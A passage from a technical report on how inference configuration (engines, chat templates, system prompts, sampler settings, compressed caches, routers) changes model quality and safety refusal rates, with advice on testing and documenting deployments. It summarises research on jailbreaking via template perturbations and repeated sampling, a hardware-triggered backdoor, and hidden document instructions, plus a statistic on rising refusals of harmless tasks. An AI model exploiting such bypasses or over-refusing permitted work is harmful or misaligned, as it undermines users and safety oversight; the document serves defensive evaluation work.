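| Compiler bug in approximate top-k | August 25–26 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out, confirmed for Haiku 3.5 |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. On Amazon's Bedrock service the share never exceeded 0.18%, so the chance of a bad reply from the same model depended on where customers bought it.

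Requests also tended to stay with the same server, so a customer who landed on the wrong one would probably stay there for the rest of the conversation, while another customer saw nothing unusual. A customer who tested the service with 200 requests could have got a clean result or a terrible one, and neither would have been representative of the whole service.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations. The top-k bug was especially hard to find because its appearance depended on the batch size, and a workaround from December 2024 had hidden it until engineers removed the workaround.

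Users began complaining in early August. On September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its customer incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. It has since added more sensitive tests and said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

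Moonshot's baseline has the same risk. If a developer's service has a fault on the day it records the reference answers, every correct host will appear to differ from the baseline. The developer should date the baseline and record it again occasionally.

### What these tests cannot show

A failed test doesn't identify the cause, because a changed system prompt, a missing sampling penalty or four-bit weights can each make the text differ from the reference. The customer usually needs the host to explain which it was, as Microsoft did for Azure.

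A passed test applies only to the prompts, dates and account the customer used. Even if all 200 test replies were fine, the true rate of faulty replies could still be about 1.5%. A dishonest host could also recognise public benchmark questions and send them to a better-configured server. Private prompts that resemble the customer's normal traffic are harder to recognise.

Stronger proof needs the host's cooperation. Cryptographic methods let a host prove it ran a particular model, but Gao and colleagues cite one that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction from a small image model. Mei and colleagues list newer methods that tolerate rounding differences and also require the host to take part.

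None of the benchmarks in OpenAI's or Moonshot's procedures tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so a host could pass all of them with a template or a compressed cache that changes the model's refusals.

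## Testing whether safety results carry over between configurations

When an operator switches inference engines or edits the chat template, refusal rates measured on the old setup may no longer apply. Few studies have tested this while holding everything else fixed. Most of the evidence concerns sampler settings, and little of it covers engines.

### Switching engines

The best controlled comparison comes from Pape and colleagues, who tested two models on harmful requests from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public safety benchmark, using the same six implementations as in their accuracy tests. The distilled DeepSeek 7B model gave harmful answers to 51.8% of requests in vLLM, and this rate varied by 8.9 percentage points between implementations. Llama 3.1 8B was consistently robust, with a rate of 2% in vLLM.

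They didn't trace the cause of the 8.9-point gap, because they changed settings one at a time only on GSM8K and GPQA. Ollama's extra BOS marker and repetition penalty lowered this model's maths scores, so they may have changed its refusals too, but rounding could also explain the gap.

Chance may also explain some of the gap. JailbreakBench's standard set has 100 harmful requests, so if Pape and colleagues used that set, the gap is about nine requests. If only nine answers changed, all in one direction, a one-sided McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.002. If 29 changed, 19 one way and 10 the other, the p-value would be 0.07. The higher count is plausible for a model whose answers changed on 27% of GSM8K questions in Ollama. The gap is also the largest among 15 possible pairs of implementations, which makes it more likely that chance inflated it. The result suggests that the engine can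 matter for a weakly defended model, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

JailbreakBench found smaller differences. Attack success rates for some models differed by at most 1 to 3 points between local runs and Together's hosted service.

Banterhearts' *Cross-Backend Safety Consistency* (2026), a self-published technical report, compares Ollama, vLLM and TGI (Hugging Face's serving engine) at temperature 0. Llama 3.2 1B refused at least 92.5% of jailbreak prompts in Ollama but only 50% in vLLM and TGI. Its overall safety score, which also covers bias and truthfulness, was about 23 points lower in vLLM and TGI. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, the gaps were between 3 and 7 points.

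The report's result is preliminary. Ollama loaded quantized GGUF files and the other engines loaded the original 16-bit weights, so the weight file and the template changed along with the engine. vLLM and TGI agreed on 95.7% of safety labels, which suggests that the prompt or the converted file caused Ollama's results to differ. Banterhearts suspects the template but says this is unproven. The report used a text pattern to identify refusals, and the resulting labels agreed with a second judge's barely more often than chance. Comparing the token IDs in Ollama and vLLM would be an easy next step.

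Differences between platforms can also be deliberate. *FloatDoor* (2026) shows that an attacker can build a model that behaves normally on one type of hardware and harmfully on another.

Reducing the number of layers a model runs may also affect its safety behaviour. Recurrent-depth models, a less common design, pass the text through the same layers several times, and the operator can choose how many times. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that reducing the number of passes was enough on its own to remove refusals.

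### Changing the chat template

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of a reply. Those tokens come right after the template's closing markers, so a faulty template could plausibly weaken refusals even when the model still writes fluent text.

Several studies from 2024 support this. *ChatBug* found that departing from the expected chat format weakened the safety training of eight models, because users don't have to follow the format as the model does. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, a tiny deviation from the template defeated refusals in six of eight open models with about 7 billion parameters. Only four of the eight had papers describing the template used in training. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on new data and found that it generally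 stayed safer with its chat format than with plain text, though safety fell with every format.

These studies tested deliberate deviations on older models, and it isn't clear how well the results apply to current chat models. The closest recent evidence comes from Olmo 3 7B, a base model without chat training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), changing only the punctuation and whitespace at the start of its answers moved the rate of harmful responses from under 1% to over 40%. A chat model should be more stable because it is trained directly on refusals. Still, a converted template that drops a line break after the assistant marker makes a similar change, so even a whitespace difference is a reason to repeat the refusal tests.

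### Adding or removing a system prompt

Added safety instructions raised refusals in the tests by Fogel and colleagues, but they don't always help. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested safeguards that add at most 2,000 characters to the system message. On OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, they raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to 3.3%, and the share of harmful agent tasks that the model completed from 4.2% to 8.3%. But they lowered the success rate of instructions hidden in documents from 18% to 10%. In one comparison, refusals of harmless agent tasks also rose, from 42.3% to 61.5%. Rates as low as 3.3% may reflect only one or two answers, but the mixed results are a good reason to test several kinds of behaviour.

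The length of a system prompt can also matter. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gave models a narrow job and measured how often they declined requests outside it as instructions were added one paragraph at a time. The share of disguised off-topic requests that a 30B Qwen3 model declined rose from 2.5% to 23.5%. A 24B Mistral model, which already declined 88.9% of undisguised ones, improved little. Accuracy on the intended job hardly changed, so an operator who shortens a system prompt and measures only accuracy would probably miss the drop in refusals.

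A test can include a system prompt without the researchers realizing it. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), the client program still sent Qwen an instruction to turn off reasoning after the researchers removed their safety text. They noticed this and named the condition "no safety prompt" to avoid claiming that the system message was empty.

### Changing the sampler settings

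In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that changing sampler settings could undo much of a chat model's safety training. On Llama 2 13B, their method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for a leading attack of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this comparison was unfair, because the method had 392 attempts at each request and the other attack had one.

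Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, drawing 49 answers per request at each of the 49 settings. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose with temperature, top-k and top-p. More random sampling lowered the chance of a harmful answer for many requests but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero for others.

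If each answer to a request has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful in two configurations. In one, the same 2% of requests always get a harmful answer, so repeating a request doesn't change the result. In the other, every request has a 2% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt. After ten attempts, 18% of requests have produced a harmful answer, and after 100 attempts 87% have. A test with one answer per request would give both configurations about the same score.

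*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) measured this effect using requests without a jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | 1 answer, temperature 0 | 1 answer, temperature 1 | 10 answers, temperature 1 | 100 answers, temperature 1 | 1,000 answers, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8% | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
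| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B with extra safety training | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

The number of attempts mattered far more than the temperature. With one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B looked slightly safer at temperature 1 than at 0.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how often a model's decision changes between runs. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four models in vLLM, with five random seeds at each temperature, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku label each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table shows the share of prompts whose five labels were not all the same.

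| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Many of these changes are mild shifts between refusal and partial help. Across all temperatures, the labels varied on 24.9% of prompts, but on only 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as a refusal. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, perhaps because some replies were incoherent. Requests for copyrighted text had by far the least stable labels.

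Within each model, prompts that more often got full help also had less stable labels. That could explain why the distilled DeepSeek model's results changed between engines and Llama 3.1 8B's didn't. A model that answers half of all harmful requests probably has many borderline cases, where a small change can switch the outcome.

Howard and colleagues ran the most recent test, on seven models including Qwen3.8 27B and three sizes of Gemma 4. They collected the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the sampled answers were still coherent refusals. But depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. Developers usually recommend temperatures far below 2.0, so a service with ordinary settings should lose fewer refusals.

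Other studies differ on how much temperature matters. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), raising temperature from 0 to 1.0 made most models more vulnerable, by widely varying amounts. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that attacks on its hardest benchmark succeeded much more often at temperatures above 0.8, and that top-p and top-k had milder effects. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness of the Llama-based models but had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones.

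*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) repeated 50 harmful inputs three times per model at a temperature of 0.01 and found that no answer changed in meaning. But at the rate Larsen measured for Llama 3.1 8B, only two or three of 50 prompts would change, and some of those changes would be between a refusal and partial help.

### Errors by the judge

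Most of these rates depend on an automatic judge, which can make two configurations look different when they aren't. If the true share of harmful answers is α, the judge will on average report

(share of harmful answers it catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. A runtime change could cause the same problem by making replies shorter or less coherent, even if the model refuses just as often.

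Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how far judges can disagree. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at Ollama's default temperature of 0.8. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counted every request as a success for the attacker, while a language model following a detailed rubric counted half. Some replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request. In another test, one type of attack scored 96.0% with the phrase judge and 2.7% with the rubric.

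A single judge model can give identical replies different labels. Larsen found 154 prompts where Qwen2.5 7B wrote the same reply five times, and Claude, the judge, gave mixed labels on nine of them. He had left Claude at its default temperature, which probably contributed. An evaluator should therefore use the same judge at temperature 0 for both configurations, give identical replies the same label automatically, and read every reply whose label changed.

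The test prompts need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts from a published benchmark that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged only one to be a clear violation, so answering the others is not necessarily a safety failure.

### How many prompts to use

An evaluator who wants to detect a 5-point drop in refusals should send the same prompts to both configurations. The number needed depends on d, the net drop, and on c, the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at a two-sided 5% significance level, the approximate number is

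n = (1.96 × √c + 0.84 × √(c − d²))² / d²

With d = 0.05, this gives:

| Prompts whose label changes (c) | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 310 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 625 |

Running the old configuration twice shows how many labels change by chance. Based on Larsen's results, a reasonable minimum seems to be about 300 prompts for greedy decoding and about 600 for a service that samples at a temperature near 1. If the two configurations get different prompts, the evaluator needs about 430 prompts per configuration to detect a fall from 95% to 90%, and about 1,090 to detect a fall from 80% to 75%.

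A benchmark with 100 requests is too small for this, because if 10% of labels change, it can reliably detect only drops of about nine points or more. Banterhearts calculated a higher minimum of 16 to 19 points for its tasks of about 100 prompts because it treated the two sets of answers as independent. The numbers in the table apply to each topic separately, so 300 mixed prompts can't show a 5-point drop on one kind of request.

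Drawing several answers per prompt matters when users can retry and one harmful answer is enough to cause damage, though it doesn't replace testing more prompts. For each configuration, the evaluator draws K answers per prompt and counts the prompt as a failure if any of them is harmful. The same paired test then applies to these per-prompt results. K has to be the same in both configurations, because a higher K raises the failure rate by itself.

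K, the number of attempts per prompt, determines how rare a failure the test can find. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one, 100 attempts have a 63% chance, and 300 have a 95% chance. Most operators can afford ten answers to each of 600 prompts. They can then run several hundred attempts on each of the few dozen prompts where a harmful answer would be most serious.

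### What to repeat after each change

After comparing the token IDs and sampler values, the evaluator can choose safety tests based on what changed. The table shows how strong the evidence is for each kind of change and which tests to repeat.

| Change | Evidence that refusals can shift | Safety tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| GPU type, batch size or kernels | Weak | About 300 harmful prompts, plus harmless ones on sensitive subjects |
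| Engine or major version | Suggestive, from one controlled study | The same sets, plus jailbreak prompts |
| Template, default prompt or reasoning switch | Strong for older models, thin for recent chat models | All of the above, plus long conversations, tool tasks and documents with hidden instructions |
| Sampler settings | Strong for repeated attempts, mixed for single answers | About 600 prompts with at least ten answers each, at the new settings |
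| Compressed cache or relaxed speculative decoding | Strong for caches of 4 bits or fewer, little for speculative decoding | The template tests, at the real temperature and with a nearly full context |
| Hosted service or router | Usually impossible to attribute to one cause | Everything the budget allows, at regular intervals |

The harmless prompts show whether a configuration that refuses more has become safer or only less useful.

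If refusals drop, the evaluator repeats the failed prompts as token IDs with every sampler value set explicitly. If the refusals come back, a default or the template caused the drop, and the operator can fix it. If they don't, the old safety result doesn't apply to the new configuration, and the operator needs a new measurement or an extra safeguard. If the drop appears only when the service samples, the operator can use the method from Howard and colleagues, which starts each reply with greedy decoding, keeps that reply if it is a refusal, and otherwise discards it and samples normally. In their tests, it raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and increased the median response time by 2.2% to 4.3% for prompts the model didn't refuse.

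## Stating the configuration in model documentation and safety claims

A refusal rate measured on one setup may not hold on another, so anyone who relies on a published rate needs to know which setup produced it. Many publications don't include this information.

### What papers and model cards report

Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five large machine-learning and language-processing conferences, covering 2023 to 2025. With the help of a language model, they found 9,018 whose authors had run open-weight models themselves, and then checked what each paper provided:

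| What the paper provides | Papers |
|---|---|
| Code, with a file listing the software it needs | 3,860 |
| Code, without such a file | 1,778 |
| A link to a site other than GitHub, which the researchers didn't inspect | 663 |
| A deleted or empty repository, but the text names the engine | 180 |
| A deleted or empty repository, and the text doesn't name the engine | 280 |
| No code, but the text names the engine | 820 |
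| No code, and the text doesn't name the engine | 1,437 |

Only 36% of the papers without code named the engine. Altogether, 1,717 papers (19%) gave neither usable code nor the engine's name. Pape and colleagues write that over a third of the accessible repositories had no file describing the software environment, but by their own counts the share was 32% of the repositories that contain code.

A file that lists the required software is also limited evidence of the configuration, because it may name vLLM without a version and normally won't include the chat template or the launch flags. Pape and colleagues searched the text of all 9,018 papers for engine names but report the results only for papers without usable code, so the overall share that names the engine is unknown. Their counts depend on a language model's reading of the papers, though they checked random samples by hand. They report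 running that model, a quantized Qwen3 235B, on vLLM 0.13.0 with greedy decoding.

Model cards matter more than papers for most operators, because developers can use them to give their configuration to everyone who downloads the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss card gives part of this configuration. It includes the weight format, a warning that the models need the Harmony format, and a statement that the main scores come from high reasoning, the default system prompt and one attempt per question. The evaluation section names no engine and gives no sampler settings. The note about 4.25-bit weights describes training, so readers have to assume that the scores come from the same format.

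The safety scores in the card are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports, for example, that both models avoided unsafe answers in 99.6% of tests on hateful content, but the section doesn't give the reasoning level. The card calls the results "default performance", which mainly means nobody had fine-tuned the models to be harmful. The reasoning level could have been high, as in the capability tests, or medium, which is the template's default.

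One result in the card shows why such details belong in a safety claim. OpenAI told the models never to output a certain phrase and then tried to trick them into it. gpt-oss-20b passed 79.3% of the tests when the instruction was in the system message and 66.1% when it was in the developer message. The larger model did about equally well with both, as did gpt-oss-20b in a similar test with a password. The official template puts a caller's system prompt in the developer message, so a host that quoted the 79.3% figure for gpt-oss-20b would probably overstate the protection its customers get.

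### A record for one deployment

Suppose a housing association runs a chatbot that answers tenants' questions and can book repairs. This table shows what its configuration record might contain. The entries are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Qwen3-8B, repository revision `3f7c…`, SHA-256 of the list of weight-file hashes `9c41…` |
| Engine | vLLM 0.28.0, container image `sha256:51fe…` |
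| Launch flags | `--revision 3f7c… --max-model-len 32768 --chat-template qwen3.jinja --enable-auto-tool-choice --tool-call-parser hermes` |
| Template | SHA-256 `e08b…`; every request sets `enable_thinking` to false |
| Rendered sample prompt | For "Hello!" with the tool list: 412 token IDs, starting 151644, 8948, 198 and ending 151667, 271, 151668, 271; full list saved |
| System prompt | Version 14, SHA-256 `a27d…`, in the system message |
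| Sampler | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20, min-p 0, all penalties off; every request sends all values |
| Limits | Context 32,768 tokens, output 1,024 tokens, stop at 151645 or 151643 |
| Parser | `hermes`, with automatic tool choice and `strict: true` for the repair tool |
| Precision | Weights and KV cache in BF16 |
| Caches and shortcuts | Prefix caching on, speculative decoding off |
| Hardware | One Nvidia L40S, driver 580.95.05 |
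| Date | Tested October 1–3, 2026 |

The example includes a sample prompt as well as the template hash because the hash only identifies a file, and the engine may format messages with something else. The sample prompt's token IDs show what the model received. The last four are an empty reasoning block, which confirms that reasoning is off. If the association doesn't want to publish its system prompt, it can publish its hash and show the text to auditors.

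Verma recommends writing the configuration record before the engine starts, because people who reconstruct it later may miss the setting that changed the score. He also suggests an automatic check that rejects a run if a field is missing or the revision is a moving label such as `main`. He can't give the exact version of transformers behind one of his own speed comparisons because it isn't in his notes.

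In another of his early results, asking a Qwen model for structured output seemed to lower its accuracy by 27 points. But reasoning was on by default in the comparison run without a required format, and the output limit cut the replies off before the answer. With reasoning off, asking for structured output did little harm or even helped. Recording the reasoning switch and the output limit for both runs would have made the difference visible.

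How detailed the record has to be depends on what someone wants to repeat. Verma distinguishes three goals:

- **Statistical:** repeated runs give average scores within a stated interval.
- **Task-level:** a paired test shows that the outcomes stay within a set tolerance, even if the wording changes.
- **Bitwise:** every token is identical.

Bitwise replay also requires the order of requests, the contents of each batch and the state of the cache at the start. A safety claim normally needs only task-level reproducibility. Recording a setting takes almost no effort, but restricting the engine to make its outputs repeatable can slow it considerably. Verma measured 38% lower throughput for Qwen3-8B after switching off recorded GPU graphs.

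Companies that keep software inventories in CycloneDX or SPDX, two machine-readable formats that also cover AI models, can store the configuration record as a separate file and put its hash in the model's entry. This works even if the format lacks fields for some settings.

### Where the reporting advice differs

The four studies that give reporting advice agree on naming the engine and its version but differ on most other items. "Assumed" in the table means the researchers treat the item as something benchmarks already report.

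| Item | Pape and colleagues | Masoudian and colleagues | Tang and Zheng | Verma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine and version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, plus commit and container |
| Exact weights and precision | Yes | No | Model identity only | Yes, with hashes |
| Sampler settings | Yes | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| Chat template | Yes | No | No | Yes, with a hash |
| Tool-call parser | No | No | Yes | Yes |
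| Hardware | Yes | No | Assumed | Yes |
| Individual results | Yes | No | Rates per episode | Yes |

Masoudian and colleagues propose the shortest list, which they call a minimum and which also includes greedy decoding for comparisons between engines. Even this list would have helped with their odd result for Qwen in vLLM, because a complete list of generation settings would show whether both engines used the same repetition penalty.

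Tang and Zheng recommend that evaluators log a rejected or empty request as a separate outcome, so that nobody mistakes it for the model's decision. They also recommend using the same interface for every model when the purpose is to compare models. An evaluator testing a deployed system should instead allow the parser and template that suit the model, and report the whole configuration. A safety claim about a service needs this second kind of test.

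Pape and colleagues adjust their advice to how much the evaluator controls. Someone who uses a hosted service should report the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every request parameter and any fingerprint the service returns. Someone who uses a router should also report the routing policy, the host that answered each request, and whether retries or fallbacks were on. Pape and colleagues say evaluators who can't fix the route or the model revision should describe the result as time-dependent. They also ask leaderboard operators to run models on both a reference implementation and a fast engine, where feasible, and publish the difference.

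For a safety claim about a self-hosted service, Verma's list is the safest starting point because it is the most complete. An operator who rents the model can't fill in most of it and should use Pape and colleagues' version for hosted services.

### What the EU code covers

Developers of general-purpose AI can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its code of practice or in another way, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement. The code's transparency chapter, in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), commits developers to keep their model documentation up to date and to give relevant information to companies that build on their models. That information includes the versions of relevant software, under Annex XII of the Act, which the commitment cites.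 But Article 53(2) exempts many openly licensed models unless they pose a systemic risk, so a company that downloads open weights may not be entitled to this information.

The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and to models rather than complete AI systems. Its principle of contextual assessment does, however, concern the setting a model runs in. According to a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the drafters assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 developers. The housing association would not be one of them.

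Developers who fall under the chapter need independent outside evaluations, with some exemptions. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can claim an exemption by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, based partly on comparable benchmark scores. The same reasoning could fail badly if applied to two configurations of one model, because compressing the cache can change refusals much more than it changes ordinary measures of quality.

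### How much a safety claim can cover

If the housing association's tests go well, its claim could cover only the exact configuration it tested, a range of configurations, or any setup that passes a conformance test. There is a reasonable case for each.

One option is to limit the claim to the exact configuration tested, on the grounds that the evidence covers nothing else. Anyone can then check whether the claim applies by comparing the running configuration with the recorded one. The main objection is that engines change often. Papers from 2026 alone used Ollama 0.13.5, 0.30.8 and 0.31.1, and Verma's book includes results from both vLLM 0.11 and 0.23. An operator who installs every update would repeatedly invalidate an exact claim.

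Retesting may cost less than this suggests, at least for a small model. Ten answers to each of 600 harmful prompts make 6,000 replies, or 2.4 million tokens at an average of 400 tokens each. Verma measured 17,686 tokens per second for Qwen3-8B on an H100 with continuous batching. At that rate, generating the replies would take less than two and a half minutes and cost about 15 cents at his assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour. The association's L40S would be slower, and the judge model and the staff who read the changed replies would cost much more than the GPU. Still, an operator could run this test before every update.

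Users who choose their own settings are a bigger problem for exact claims. The association avoids this problem because its application sets every value. A company that sells access to a model would have to fix the settings, as Moonshot does for temperature and top-p, or limit the claim to its defaults. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either. OpenAI acknowledges this in the gpt-oss card, warning that some companies will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products.

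**A range of configurations.** This option suits users who choose their own settings. The operator tests several temperatures, for example, and sets the server to reject values outside the tested range. Combinations add up quickly. Two engine versions, four temperatures, three system prompts and two cache formats make 48 configurations. With the figures above, the GPU cost would still be only about $7, but the statistics get weaker. If a configuration gives no harmful answers to n prompts, the upper limit on its true rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which is 0.5% for 600 prompts. For a statement about m configurations at once, the limit is approximately

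ln(m / 0.05) / n

For 48 configurations and 600 prompts, this is 1.1%.

Testing only the ends of a range can also miss the worst setting. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B refused fewer harmful requests with a 4-bit cache than with a 2-bit one. Engine versions are a bigger problem for range claims because they don't form a scale. Results for two releases do little to predict results for the next, so a range claim covers updates no better than an exact claim does.

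A claim can cover **any setup that passes a conformance test**. This option handles updates best, because the operator can rerun the test on each new version. Other hosts can run it too. The published suites for gpt-oss and Kimi work this way, but they don't measure refusals, so a claim about refusals needs a test that does. That test should also cover instruction following, because an 8-bit cache made Qwen2.5 7B worse at it without changing its refusals.

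The operator has to subtract a conformance test's tolerance from the claim. If the tested configuration refused 95% of harmful requests and the test allows a loss of 3 points, the operator can claim a refusal rate of at most 92% for other setups. If the operator compares each version only with the one before it, five updates could lower the rate by 15 points without failing the test. The operator should therefore compare every new version with the original results.

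Users who run the model themselves will rarely run a conformance test, and a test at one temperature doesn't cover another. But some parts of the configuration can be checked exactly. If two engines send the model identical token IDs, the prompt can't explain a difference in refusals. Identical logits would rule out nearly every cause before the sampler, but only a few engines can guarantee them, and only for some models and hardware.

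Most operators would probably do best to name the exact configuration in the claim, repeat a refusal test after each engine update to check that the results match the originals, and give a tested range for the few settings that users can change. Developers of open-weight models should publish their exact configuration and the refusal test so that hosts can check whether their own setup behaves the same way.

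### Rewriting a vague claim

The housing association might be tempted to write on its website: "Our chatbot uses a safety-tested model that refuses harmful requests." The developer did the safety testing, probably on another engine and with another system prompt. The sentence also gives no refusal rate, so no result could contradict it. With invented results, a precise version might be:

> We tested the chatbot on October 1–3, 2026, in the configuration described in record 14. We sent it 600 harmful requests in English, each as a single message. On the first attempt, it gave a harmful answer to 12 of them (2.0%, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 3.5%). When we sent each request ten times, 41 of the 600 got at least one harmful answer. The chatbot refused 9 of 300 harmless questions on sensitive subjects. A judge model labelled the answers, and our staff read every answer it labelled harmful.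 Tenants can't change the sampler settings. We did not test other languages or long conversations.

The precise version sounds worse than the vague one but is much more useful. An auditor who loads the same configuration and gets 40 harmful answers on the first attempt has good evidence that something is wrong. The figure for ten attempts shows what a persistent user could get, and the association can use the last sentence to decide what to test next.

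Tang and Zheng found that Ollama rejects tool requests for some models, and they limit this result to version 0.30.8. They expect the mechanism to last, because Ollama checks a setting in the model's template before it runs the model, but they don't claim that later versions will reject the same models. A safety claim can likewise separate what should survive an update from what may not.

### Changes that should trigger a new test

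Planned changes are easy to catch because someone edits the record. The table lists changes that can happen without anyone deciding to change the model's behaviour.

| Event | Where it shows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A server restarts without a fixed revision and downloads newer files | Checkpoint or template hash | Full safety test if the weights or the rendered prompt changed |
| Someone rebuilds the container, and it installs a newer engine | Engine version | Refusal test against the original results |
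| The service expands onto another type of GPU | Hardware entry, startup log | Check that the cache format is unchanged, then run the refusal test |
| A colleague adds a tool or rewords the system prompt | Rendered sample prompt | Full safety test, including tool tasks |
| An updated application starts to send its own sampler or reasoning settings | Request log | Restore the old values, or test the new ones with repeated answers |
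| A router switches to another host | Host name saved with each reply | Full safety test of the new host, or block it |
| The template inserts today's date | Rendered sample prompt | None, if only the date changed |

A claim can also go out of date while the configuration stays the same. Somebody may publish a new jailbreak, or the chatbot may open to people who write in another language. If the judge model is a hosted service, its provider may replace it, and later results would not be comparable with earlier ones. The operator should keep the original replies so that a new judge can label them again. An expiry date on the claim, perhaps three or six months after the test, also helps because nobody will notice every change.
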